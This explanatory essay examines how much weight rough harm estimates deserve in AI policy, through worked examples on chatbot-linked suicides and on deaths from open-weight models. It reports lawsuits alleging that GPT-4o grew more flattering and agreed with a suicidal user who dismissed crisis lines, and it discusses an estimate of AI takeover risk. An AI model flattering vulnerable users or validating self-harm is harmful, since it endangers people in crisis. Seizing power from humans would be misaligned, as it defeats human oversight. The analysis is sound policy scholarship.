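# How much weight back-of-envelope harm estimates deserve in AI policy arguments

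## What these estimates are and how they enter an argument

A back-of-envelope estimate is a quick figure for something nobody has counted. The estimator splits it into a few factors, guesses each one and multiplies them. It is also called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who set such problems for his students. In arguments about AI policy, the unknown quantity is usually a harm, such as deaths among chatbot users, dollars lost to cyberattacks or the chance that a terrorist builds a weapon with a model's help. Campaigners, economists and AI companies all produce these figures, but they disagree about how much weight the figures deserve in government or company decisions.

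Regulators now ask for risk estimates too. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods and that specialists have not agreed on what they are.

### A worked example

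Suppose a hardware shop hires out ladders, and the town council wants to know how many people a year go to hospital after falling from one. Nobody keeps the figure. The town has 50,000 households. Perhaps the average household hires a ladder once in five years, and perhaps one hire in 5,000 ends in a fall bad enough for hospital. Then:

50,000 × 0.2 × 1/5,000 = 2 falls a year

The estimate has three inputs, or parameters. The number of households is on record, the shop could supply the number of hires, and the fall rate is a guess. The main attraction of the method is that writing the parameters down lets anyone see where better data would help most. Here, asking the hospital about falls would improve the estimate more than a better census would.

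Engineers use a more demanding version of the same idea. Jackson and colleagues trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities using a logic tree. The approach suits systems whose possible failures engineers can list in advance. People use general-purpose AI systems for almost anything, so engineers cannot make such a list for them. Back-of-envelope estimates of AI harm also usually lack data on the individual failures.

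### Counterfactual and expected harm

The figure of two falls a year counts only falls from hired ladders. To work out the harm the hire scheme does, the council also needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the scheme. Some households would pay a professional or leave their gutters alone, and others would borrow a neighbour's ladder. Suppose 7,500 of the 10,000 yearly hires would become climbs on borrowed ladders, which are twice as dangerous because they are older. Those climbs would produce three falls a year, so the scheme prevents one fall a year overall, even though two people fall from its ladders. If borrowed ladders are only as dangerous as hired ones, the climbs would produce 1.5 falls, and the scheme adds half a fall a year. Whether the scheme adds or prevents falls therefore depends on numbers that are not in the original multiplication.

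Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a river wall might have a 90% chance of holding through the next decade, a 9% chance of a leak that costs $1 million and a 1% chance of a collapse that costs $50 million. The expected harm is 0.09 × $1 million + 0.01 × $50 million, or $590,000. This is the average over a very long run of such decades, though no single decade would cost that amount. The collapse accounts for about 85% of the expected harm, despite having only a 1% chance of happening.

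Analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to put deaths and dollars on one scale. The VSL is the money people give up for a small cut in their own risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), people pay $90 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $9 million.

### Why the mean and the median come apart

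The figure of two falls a year is a point estimate, which is a single number. A distribution assigns a probability to every value the estimator thinks possible. People often summarise it by its median, its mean, or a 90% range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The median has half the probability on either side, and the mean, also called the expected value, is the probability-weighted average. For the river wall, the median loss is zero and the mean loss is $590,000.

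The gap between the mean and the median matters most when several uncertain factors multiply. Suppose the council knows the fall rate only to within a factor of ten either way, and treats 1 in 50,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 as equally likely. The median is still 1 in 5,000, but the mean is about 1 in 1,350, which is 3.7 times higher, because the top value raises the average far more than the bottom value lowers it. If the number of hires is just as uncertain (0.02, 0.2 or 2 per household per year, all equally likely), its mean is also 3.7 times its median. Multiplying the medians gives 2 falls a year, as before, while multiplying the means gives 27.

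Only the 27 is an expected value, and only if the two unknowns are independent. If a high hire rate always goes with a high fall rate, say because frequent hiring brings in many novices, the three possible totals are 0.02, 2 and 200, and their average is 67. If practice makes people safer, so that the highest hire rate goes with the lowest fall rate, all three totals are 2. The same guesses about each factor can give an expected harm of 2, 27 or 67, depending on how the two rates are related, which most back-of-envelope estimates leave unstated. In the independent case, four fifths of the average comes from one of the nine combinations, the one with 200 falls. A distribution whose average depends this heavily on rare extremes has a fat tail, and in some distributions, such as power laws, the dependence is much stronger.

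Readers of a published estimate often cannot tell whether it is a mean, a median or some other central value. A US National Academies committee reviewing a federal bulletin on risk assessment found that the bulletin's term "central estimate" could refer to a mean, the most representative value or a weighted estimate. The committee agreed with the bulletin that a single estimate of risk is sometimes misleading. Forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that the usual scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean, while what people understand by someone's "true belief" may be closer to the median.

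### Break-even values

Many decisions can be made without knowing the exact number. Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed the White House office that reviews regulations, gives the example of a company considering buying some apartments. The purchase would be profitable if they rent for more than $800 a month. The company does not know what rent they will bring in, but worse apartments nearby rent for $900, so it should buy. The $800 is the break-even value, the value of a parameter at which the recommended decision changes.

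The council can reason in the same way. It can do nothing, or it can require a stabiliser on every hired ladder at a cost of $300,000 a year. Say that stabilisers would halve the number of falls and that each fall costs $100,000 in treatment and lost work. The rule would then save $50,000 for each fall expected without it, and would break even at six such falls a year. A council that multiplied its medians and got 2 would do nothing, while one that multiplied its means and got 27 would pass the rule. Neither has to defend its exact figure, because the decision depends only on whether the expected number is above or below six, and a year of hospital records would probably settle that.

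Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, instructs US agencies to reason this way. An agency that cannot put a monetary value on an important benefit should ask how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. That wording comes from the 2003 text, which the government reinstated in February 2025 when it rescinded a newer version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Agencies do not always do this analysis. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars although, on most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the benefits it could monetize by at least $200 million. It cited other considerations, including the anguish of parents who run over their own children. Sunstein notes that it did no formal break-even analysis, so it never said how much those considerations would have to be worth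 to justify the rule. He finds the method most useful when an agency can put at least a lower or upper bound on the unknown value. Without one, he advises looking for comparable cases where someone has already assigned a value.

### Four jobs for an estimate

People ask quite different things of these figures, and the evidence a figure needs depends on what happens if it is wrong.

The least demanding use of an estimate is to show that a risk is worth studying. A mistake here wastes some researchers' time. If the council sees a one-in-nine chance of 200 falls a year, it has enough reason to call the hospital, even if its guesses are poor. The estimate does not have to be accurate, but it has to name its factors, so that researchers know what to measure, and describe a way the harm could really happen.

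Ranking risks against each other requires more of the estimates. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to order risks by impact weighted by likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard as one reason for its survey, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. A large error shared by every risk can leave the order unchanged, as when every probability is three times too high. The order can be wrong, though, if errors affect some risks more than others or if the scale measures different kinds of harm unevenly. The survey's scale counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If a life is valued at $9 million, 1 million deaths come to $9 trillion, ninety times the financial threshold, so a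 risk that mostly causes financial losses reaches the top of the scale far more easily than one that mostly causes deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that the points on the scale may not be equivalent, and they describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

An estimate that triggers a rule must be accurate near the threshold, and different assessors must get roughly the same answer. Other industries use such thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These two limits differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate with a hundredfold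 90% range could stretch from one to the other and would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. A company that must stay under a limit also has a motive to produce a low estimate. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would use the computing power spent on training as a first filter and a model's measured capabilities as the main trigger. They consider risk estimates the ideal trigger in principle but too unreliable for now, and want them to "inform, but not determine" decisions.

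Harm estimates are hardest to use for justifying a burdensome restriction. The estimate has to show how much of the harm the restriction would remove, which is a claim about the counterfactual, and that this outweighs the burden the restriction imposes. The people who bear that burden may also reject the assumptions. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual test for a major US regulation, is weakest in these cases. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) identifies a "major blind spot" where analysts cannot put probabilities on the outcomes with reasonable confidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add the political argument that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, so those who call for the limits must defend their probabilities, including against the charge that they are too high. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly.

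### Three views on weight

One view is that decision-makers should act on the expected value alone. Strata of the World (2020), a personal blog, argues that always picking the option with the highest expected value does the most good over many decisions. The blogger adds that the thousandth life saved counts as much as the first, whereas extra euros lose value as their number grows. The argument is weaker for a single decision, because a fifty-fifty bet on saving 1,000 lives can lose, and then a smaller but certain rescue would have been better. Defenders can reply that governments make many decisions, and that the averaging works across all of them even if each kind of disaster comes up only once.

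On a second view, the estimate is one input among several, and the rougher it is, the less it counts. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this view in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 would save two lives through medical research. Ranking by expected value alone favours the research, because the method does not penalise wild guesses. Karnofsky proposes averaging the estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed without the estimate, and weighting each by its precision. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation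 of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. Karnofsky concedes that the choice of prior is hard to justify formally, so he leaves much of the adjustment to judgement.

Others would keep some of these numbers out of public policy altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position on probabilities of human extinction from AI, which in their view rest on neither comparable past events nor a tested theory. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decision-makers, and they see a place in policy for forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects. One reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reaches a similar position by asking whether observation can correct a number. Hospital data would soon have exposed a tenfold error in the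 fatality rate of Covid-19, whereas no observation short of the catastrophe would expose one in a probability of extinction. The essay adds that governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. In such cases, they can fund several approaches at once, set limits on harms they can observe, and look for the cheapest reversible measures.

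## Suicides among chatbot users: a count of people exposed

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 10 September 2025 he did a back-of-envelope estimate aloud, after the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked him in an interview what he worried about. About 15,000 people a week die by suicide, Altman said, and about a tenth of the world talks to ChatGPT. That gives:

15,000 × 0.1 = 1,500 users a week

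In the Singju Post's transcript, he added the hedge "assuming this is right". He went on to say, "They probably talked about it. We probably didn't save their lives."

Both inputs are close to the best available figures. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 727,000 suicides in 2021, or about 14,000 a week, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's population of about 8.2 billion. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* attributes the user figure to Altman. Using the WHO count lowers the estimate from 1,500 suicides a week among users to 1,400.

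The multiplication also assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Low- and middle-income countries have 73% of the world's suicides but about five sixths of its people, so the rate in rich countries is nearly twice the rate elsewhere. If half of ChatGPT's users live in rich countries, the figure rises from 1,400 to about 1,750. Differences in age and illness could move it further in either direction, but these errors are small for an estimate made in the middle of an interview.

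Altman's remark that the users "probably talked about it" is a bigger assumption, because nothing in the calculation supports it. The 1,500 includes anyone who asked ChatGPT for a recipe on Monday and died by suicide on Friday. Fortune (2025) described the number as 1,500 people with suicidal thoughts who may have spoken to the system before they died.

### How many users talk about suicide

OpenAI published figures on the conversations themselves seven weeks later. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder turned the first share into people:

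800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million users a week

OpenAI has to use software to find these conversations among hundreds of millions, and it warns that small differences in method can change the result a great deal. It explains in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 0.1% of users show such signs, and that the software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. The post gives neither error rate, so readers can't correct the 1.2 million figure for these errors. They also can't multiply it by 52 to get a yearly number of people, since the same person may appear in many weeks.

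Altman's figure counts all users who die by suicide, while OpenAI's counts users who talk about suicide with the chatbot. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, and most people in OpenAI's larger group survive. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult who dies by suicide. At 20 attempts per death, 1,400 deaths a week among users would imply about 28,000 attempts. Even if the software flagged everyone who made them, those people would be only about 2% of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's count.

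### The missing factor

Both figures measure exposure, meaning how many people at risk come into contact with the product. To get from exposure to harm, an estimator needs one more parameter, the change in risk due to use:

extra deaths = deaths expected without ChatGPT × proportional change in risk due to use

The figure of 1,400 a week is a fairly good estimate of the first term on the right, the number of today's users who would die by suicide each week if ChatGPT did not exist. It uses the suicide rate from 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The calculation would therefore give the same figure whether ChatGPT had doubled its users' suicide rate or halved it.

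If ChatGPT use raises the risk of suicide by 5%, it causes 70 extra deaths a week, or about 3,600 a year. If it lowers the risk by 5%, it prevents the same number. If it has no effect, the total is zero, however many users die. Neither Altman's sum nor OpenAI's percentages show whether use raises or lowers the risk. The exposure figures are still reason enough to study the question, because even a 1% change in risk would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year.

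The change in risk is also an average over very different people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 paper on chatbot safety, describes many of the benefits as real, but also a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusion or a suicidal crisis. Suppose that 4% of the 1,400 belong to such a minority and that use raises their risk by half, while it lowers everyone else's by 5%. ChatGPT would then cause 28 deaths a week and prevent 67. It would be true both that it kills over a thousand people a year and that it saves about 2,000 on balance. The number of deaths caused matters for deciding what to fix, because a company might be able to prevent those deaths without losing the 67 lives saved each week, while the net figure matters for deciding whether people would be better off without the product.

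When Altman wondered whether ChatGPT "could have said something better", he was comparing the existing chatbot with an improved one. By that standard, a death can count as a failure even if the chatbot did nothing to cause it. Earlier in the interview, he had implicitly compared ChatGPT with no chatbot when he called it gratifying to hear about all the lives ChatGPT had saved, though he didn't say how many.

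### What people did with the figures

OpenAI cited its percentages as evidence that these conversations are "extremely rare", in a post mainly about how much its replies had improved. Critics multiplied those percentages by the number of users. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at the University of California, San Francisco, told Health Tech World that even 0.07%, the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, "can be quite a few people" among hundreds of millions. Futurism's *Suicide Machine* combined that share with the suicide figure and wrote of "millions of people, every week". The two shares together come to at most 1.76 million people, and fewer once people in both groups are counted only once. The percentage and the headcount express the same measurement, so switching between them changes how alarming it sounds but adds no information about what the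 chatbot did.

The lawsuits are based on individual cases. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and said that ChatGPT was their son's "suicide coach", PolitiFact reports. Seven more suits followed in November, when *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) covered another teenager's death. Florida sued in June 2026. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) asserts that without ChatGPT, Raine "might still be alive", as might two people killed at Florida State University in 2025 by a gunman, minutes after the chatbot explained to him how to operate his handgun. These claims about how particular deaths might have been avoided rest on Raine's and the gunman's chat records.

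A suit filed the same month uses such a record to argue that ChatGPT's design was a "substantial factor" in the July 2025 death of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. According to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in 18 months. Her mother's lawyers concede that the early replies were appropriate, including one in March 2024 that urged her to call a helpline and talk to someone she trusted. They say that later updates to GPT-4o, which she was using, made it more flattering and more likely to prolong conversations, and that in her last days it agreed with her when she dismissed crisis lines.

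A court could accept all of that even if ChatGPT lowers the suicide rate among its users as a whole, because the legal question is whether the design contributed to one death. The complaint comes closer to addressing the effect on users as a whole when it invokes a California test under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The lawyers say that they do, since the dangers include suicide, and that safer designs were feasible. They address how bad the outcome is, but not how often it happens or how often the same features help someone. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

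OpenAI changed the product during the same period. In August 2025 it said that it planned parental controls and that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Two weeks later Altman told Carlson that it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents, though he said this was not yet a final position. By then OpenAI had begun to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). Florida's lawyers object that the parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts, and that even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations".

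In October OpenAI updated its default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that in real use, the model's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its guidelines 65% less often after the update. On a set of deliberately hard test conversations, 91% of the new model's replies passed OpenAI's automated grading, up from 77%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, although any two of them agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

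These figures measure replies. To estimate deaths avoided, we would also need to know how many deaths bad replies cause, and we don't. Cutting bad replies by 65% might prevent 13 deaths a week if they cause 20, but only about one if they cause two. The improvement is still good evidence that OpenAI can change how its model behaves, and the change is probably for the better.

### Attempts to measure the effect

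By late 2026 no study appears to have estimated how chatbot use changes the risk of dying by suicide, though researchers have measured several related things. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, a November 2026 study based on Reddit posts and a survey of users, notes that "we know comparatively little" about how people with suicidal thoughts use chatbots.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, compared the answers that people get in the ordinary apps with those that software developers get through a direct connection. This comparison can reveal dangerous answers, but it doesn't measure what people do after reading them. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with depression or anxiety whether they would turn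 to a chatbot, and noted that nobody knew how common the intention was. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a much larger survey, of 3,466 American adolescents, in which 13.0% said that a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts. This is worrying and makes a harmful effect on some users more plausible, but it relies on the adolescents' own accounts of what the chatbot meant, and the survey did not establish whether their risk rose.

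There is also some evidence of benefit. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a chatbot built for mental health care, cites a handful of studies suggesting that such tools can improve symptoms. General-purpose chatbots may do worse because they lack the clinical design, and improving mood is not the same as preventing deaths. Press reports are weaker evidence still. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians thought a chatbot had played a part, and it advises caution with media accounts. Newspapers rarely have reason to report on someone who talked to a chatbot and stayed alive, so a collection of press cases would lean towards harm even if chatbots prevented more suicides than they caused.

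Comparing users with non-users would not show whether chatbots raise suicide risk either. People may turn to chatbots because they are in distress, in which case heavy users would have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot helped them. The adolescent review cites a long-running study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, so the causation runs at least partly in that direction. Florida's complaint cites a four-week trial at the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier. But the participants chose how much time to spend, so that comparison has the same weakness.

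A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but it would have to follow roughly 150 million people for a year to detect a 5% change in deaths reliably. That estimate uses the standard formula for comparing two equal groups and the world rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year. Only a company of OpenAI's size has that many users. It could release a new safety feature to a random half of them first, which would show whether the feature saves lives, but not whether ChatGPT does. Suicide attempts are at least twenty times as common as deaths, so a trial that counted attempts would need only around 7 million people. However, many attempts never lead to hospital treatment, and OpenAI would need permission to link its users' accounts to their medical records.

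## A hundred thousand deaths a year from open-weight models

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate deaths that had not happened, so unlike Altman he had no count to start from. Anthropic had just released its model Claude Opus 4, and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. Anthropic kept the model's trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers, where it could block dangerous requests. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the weights and train the safeguards away.

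Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that openly releasing models this capable would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Unlike Altman, he stated his counterfactual, a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

### Two inputs and a gap

Most of the deaths in the estimate come from a small chance of a pandemic about as lethal as COVID-19. Greenblatt takes COVID to have killed around 30 million people, and thinks that open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%", meaning percentage points. That gives:

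30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

This is less than a third of his total. If "somewhat more" means 0.15 percentage points, the estimate rises to 45,000. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics that kill 30 million people would require the yearly chance to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the figure he wrote down.

He mentions two things that could fill the gap, but gives no number for either. One is that pandemic deaths have a fat tail, so the average pandemic of this kind could be much worse than COVID. If the yearly chance rises by only 0.1 percentage points, the average pandemic has to kill 100 million people. If nine in ten such pandemics kill 30 million, the tenth has to kill 730 million, about 9% of everyone alive.

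The other is that an early attack might attract so much publicity that others copy it, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States. Suppose there is a 95% chance that this doesn't happen and the rise stays at 0.1 points. In the remaining 5% of cases, the rise would have to be about 4.8 points, or one extra COVID every 21 years.

Either story could be true, but they are different predictions, and 70,000 of the 100,000 deaths depend on one or a mixture of them. Greenblatt calls the estimate "quite uncertain", mainly because it depends on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. He adds in a footnote that he understands it to be similar to estimates by experts in the field. A threefold discrepancy is not large for such a guess, but because of it, a reader who disagrees with the 100,000 can't tell which input to argue about.

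Greenblatt also compares a world with many such open models to a world with none, a choice no single company faces. If one developer withholds a model and a rival releases an equally capable one six months later, withholding it prevents at most about 50,000 expected deaths, rather than 100,000 every year. An open model also adds less risk the more help people can already get from closed ones, and the closed models of 2025 were not as well guarded as his comparison assumes. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, already on sale without the safeguards he assumes, could give substantial help with these weapons.

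Researchers call this added part the marginal risk and still know little about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the counterfactual risk of open models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with what people can already get elsewhere.

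### From deaths to dollars

Greenblatt next values each death at $1 million to $10 million, a range he finds reasonable once it includes the wider economic damage of a pandemic:

100,000 × $1 million = $100 billion a year

100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion a year

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so the harm comes to roughly 0.1% to 1% of GDP. He doubts that open release brings extra benefits that large compared with selling access to the same model with its weights closed. He therefore judges release harmful, leaving aside any effect on later and larger risks. His written inputs support an estimate of 30,000 deaths, and benefits of only $30 billion to $300 billion would be enough to offset that harm.

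Estimates with similar dollar totals can also have very different death counts. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates about $100 billion a year in one scenario, but that figure is based on 12,000 deaths, each valued at about eight times the low end of Greenblatt's range.

Estimates of the benefits don't settle the comparison. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and a colleague calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever those are better. That is a quarter of Greenblatt's lower figure, but close to the $30 billion. Part of the savings is income that sellers of closed models would lose, so the gain to the whole economy is smaller. But the estimate covers only what people pay to run models, and leaves out research and any new products that cheap models make possible.

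Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found few studies of the economic value of open-weight models, so they looked at related fields. They cite a study projecting that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of GDP in the long run. If open-weight AI contributed the same share, it would be worth more than $2 trillion a year, twice the top of Greenblatt's range of harm. The two benefit figures differ by a factor of about 100, and his whole range falls between them. Neither figure isolates the models capable enough to help a terrorist. If most of the economic benefit comes from weaker models, restricting only the dangerous ones would sacrifice little of it.

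The estimate is more useful for a smaller decision, whether developers of such models should filter hazardous virology out of the training data, as Greenblatt wants. Terrorists could retrain a model on the missing material, but he guesses that filtering would still cut the risk by half or two thirds. Halving it would save 50,000 expected lives a year. Even if his estimate is a hundred times too high, halving the risk would save 500, worth $500 million to $5 billion at the value he puts on a life, so filtering would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. He also thinks that better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, whatever companies do with their weights.

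### Why he would not campaign against release

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that releasing these models is probably beneficial on balance. He sets the 100,000 deaths against a far larger toll that he expects from later AI systems, which could do all the intellectual work that humans do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover, in which such systems seize power from humans, at roughly 30%. Counting takeover and other causes, he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people:

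0.20 × 8.2 billion = 1.64 billion expected deaths

A year of deaths from open-weight models is about 1/16,000 of the larger toll. If open release reduces the larger toll by more than that fraction, it prevents more deaths than it causes in a year.

Most of the 20% comes from takeover. Greenblatt later guessed, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for Redwood Research, the safety organisation where he works, that about half of all people would die if AI took over. At a 30% chance of takeover, that accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points. Each percentage point off the chance of takeover is then worth 41 million expected lives, so a year of 100,000 deaths from open release is offset if release lowers that chance from 30% to 29.998%. For five years of deaths at the same rate, the break-even value is 29.988%. Nobody can estimate the chance of takeover that precisely, let alone how much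 open-weight models change it.

Greenblatt does give reasons to expect a reduction. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model and study its internal workings, which helps them find ways to make AI safer. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do. He also lists effects in the other direction, such as outside researchers using open models to make AI more capable. He believes the net effect is good, but says he won't fully justify this because it depends on "tricky quantitative questions".

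The verdict therefore depends on how much release changes the larger toll, which he never quantifies, and hardly at all on his figure of 100,000. If the true figure were a million deaths a year, release would still need to reduce the larger toll by only one part in 1,640, and anyone who thinks release helps at all could easily believe it helps that much. The same reasoning works equally well against release. Someone who thinks open models make takeover very slightly more likely, say 30.01% instead of 30%, would add 410,000 expected deaths to the 100,000.

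The size of the larger risk matters too. Greenblatt says that if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks reasonably, the deaths probably wouldn't be worth accepting. If there is a 1% chance of takeover and a takeover would kill half of humanity, the expected toll is 41 million, and release would have to reduce it by about one part in 410 to offset a hundred thousand deaths. That fraction is small, but large enough that one could reasonably ask for evidence that release would achieve it.

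Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release, partly because he thinks advocates can achieve more elsewhere, but also because release means "a large tax in blood" for a benefit he considers far from certain. If he acted on expected value alone, only the first reason would matter. The second is close to Karnofsky's view that a rough estimate should count for less. Greenblatt would also consider it an aggressive act for a company to release such a model without approval from an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly.

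He advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against release either. Open models are popular, and he expects that fighting their supporters would hurt the campaigners politically. He still wants companies held to the safety promises they have made. But he expects open release to become harmful once models can make AI research progress perhaps 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

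### What readers objected to

Vasco Grilo, commenting under the post, compared the estimate with deaths from past epidemics and pandemics, which he had calculated killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At the 2025 population, that rate gives 2.36 million deaths a year, so another 100,000 would be a 4.2% increase. Grilo said he had little idea whether that was too low or too high.

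The comparison shows little more than that 100,000 deaths a year is not absurd. Grilo's rate adds up to about 3.6% of the population over 124 years. The 1918 influenza alone killed about 2.8%, assuming the common estimate of 50 million deaths in a population of 1.8 billion, so the baseline mostly reflects one disaster. It also contains no information about how many terrorists would use an AI model. Grilo asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths, and Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models that drew on expert surveys, but thought they were not yet public. Readers at the time could not check his claim that experts agreed with him.

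Other readers disputed Greenblatt's 0.1% probability in the LessWrong comments on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. One thought it too low and asked how he had arrived at it. Another argued for a lower figure because terrorists rarely try to maximise damage, since plenty of cheap and destructive plots need no biology and nobody carries them out. Greenblatt agreed that the scarcity of people who want to maximise damage lowers the risk substantially, but answered that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability as low as his.

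One commenter disputed the benefits, writing that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The commenter argued that a developer could therefore release small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep the large ones closed without hindering research much. Someone replying conceded that further open models might well make no difference, but predicted that researchers would move to somewhat bigger ones.

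This is a good objection to the claim that release helps, but it hardly weakens Greenblatt's arithmetic. Suppose all safety research on open models cuts the risk of takeover by a hundredth, from 30% to 29.7%, which saves 12.3 million expected lives. If nine tenths of that benefit comes from small models, the large ones still save 1.23 million, about twelve times the 100,000 deaths. An argument that release raises the risk of takeover is much more damaging. Another commenter pointed out that open weights would give near-frontier abilities to states such as North Korea, which probably can't build such models themselves. If that raised the risk from 30% to 30.03%, it would cancel the whole 1.23 million.

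### The debate in 2026

Open-weight models became an urgent political question in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese developers. American companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

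The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't recall a model after release. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness brings competition and lower costs. They don't estimate either the harm or the benefit. Critics of open models gave no estimates either. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by such models could become "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI later signed the letter. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained that everyone involved seemed to be deliberately keeping the debate shallow.

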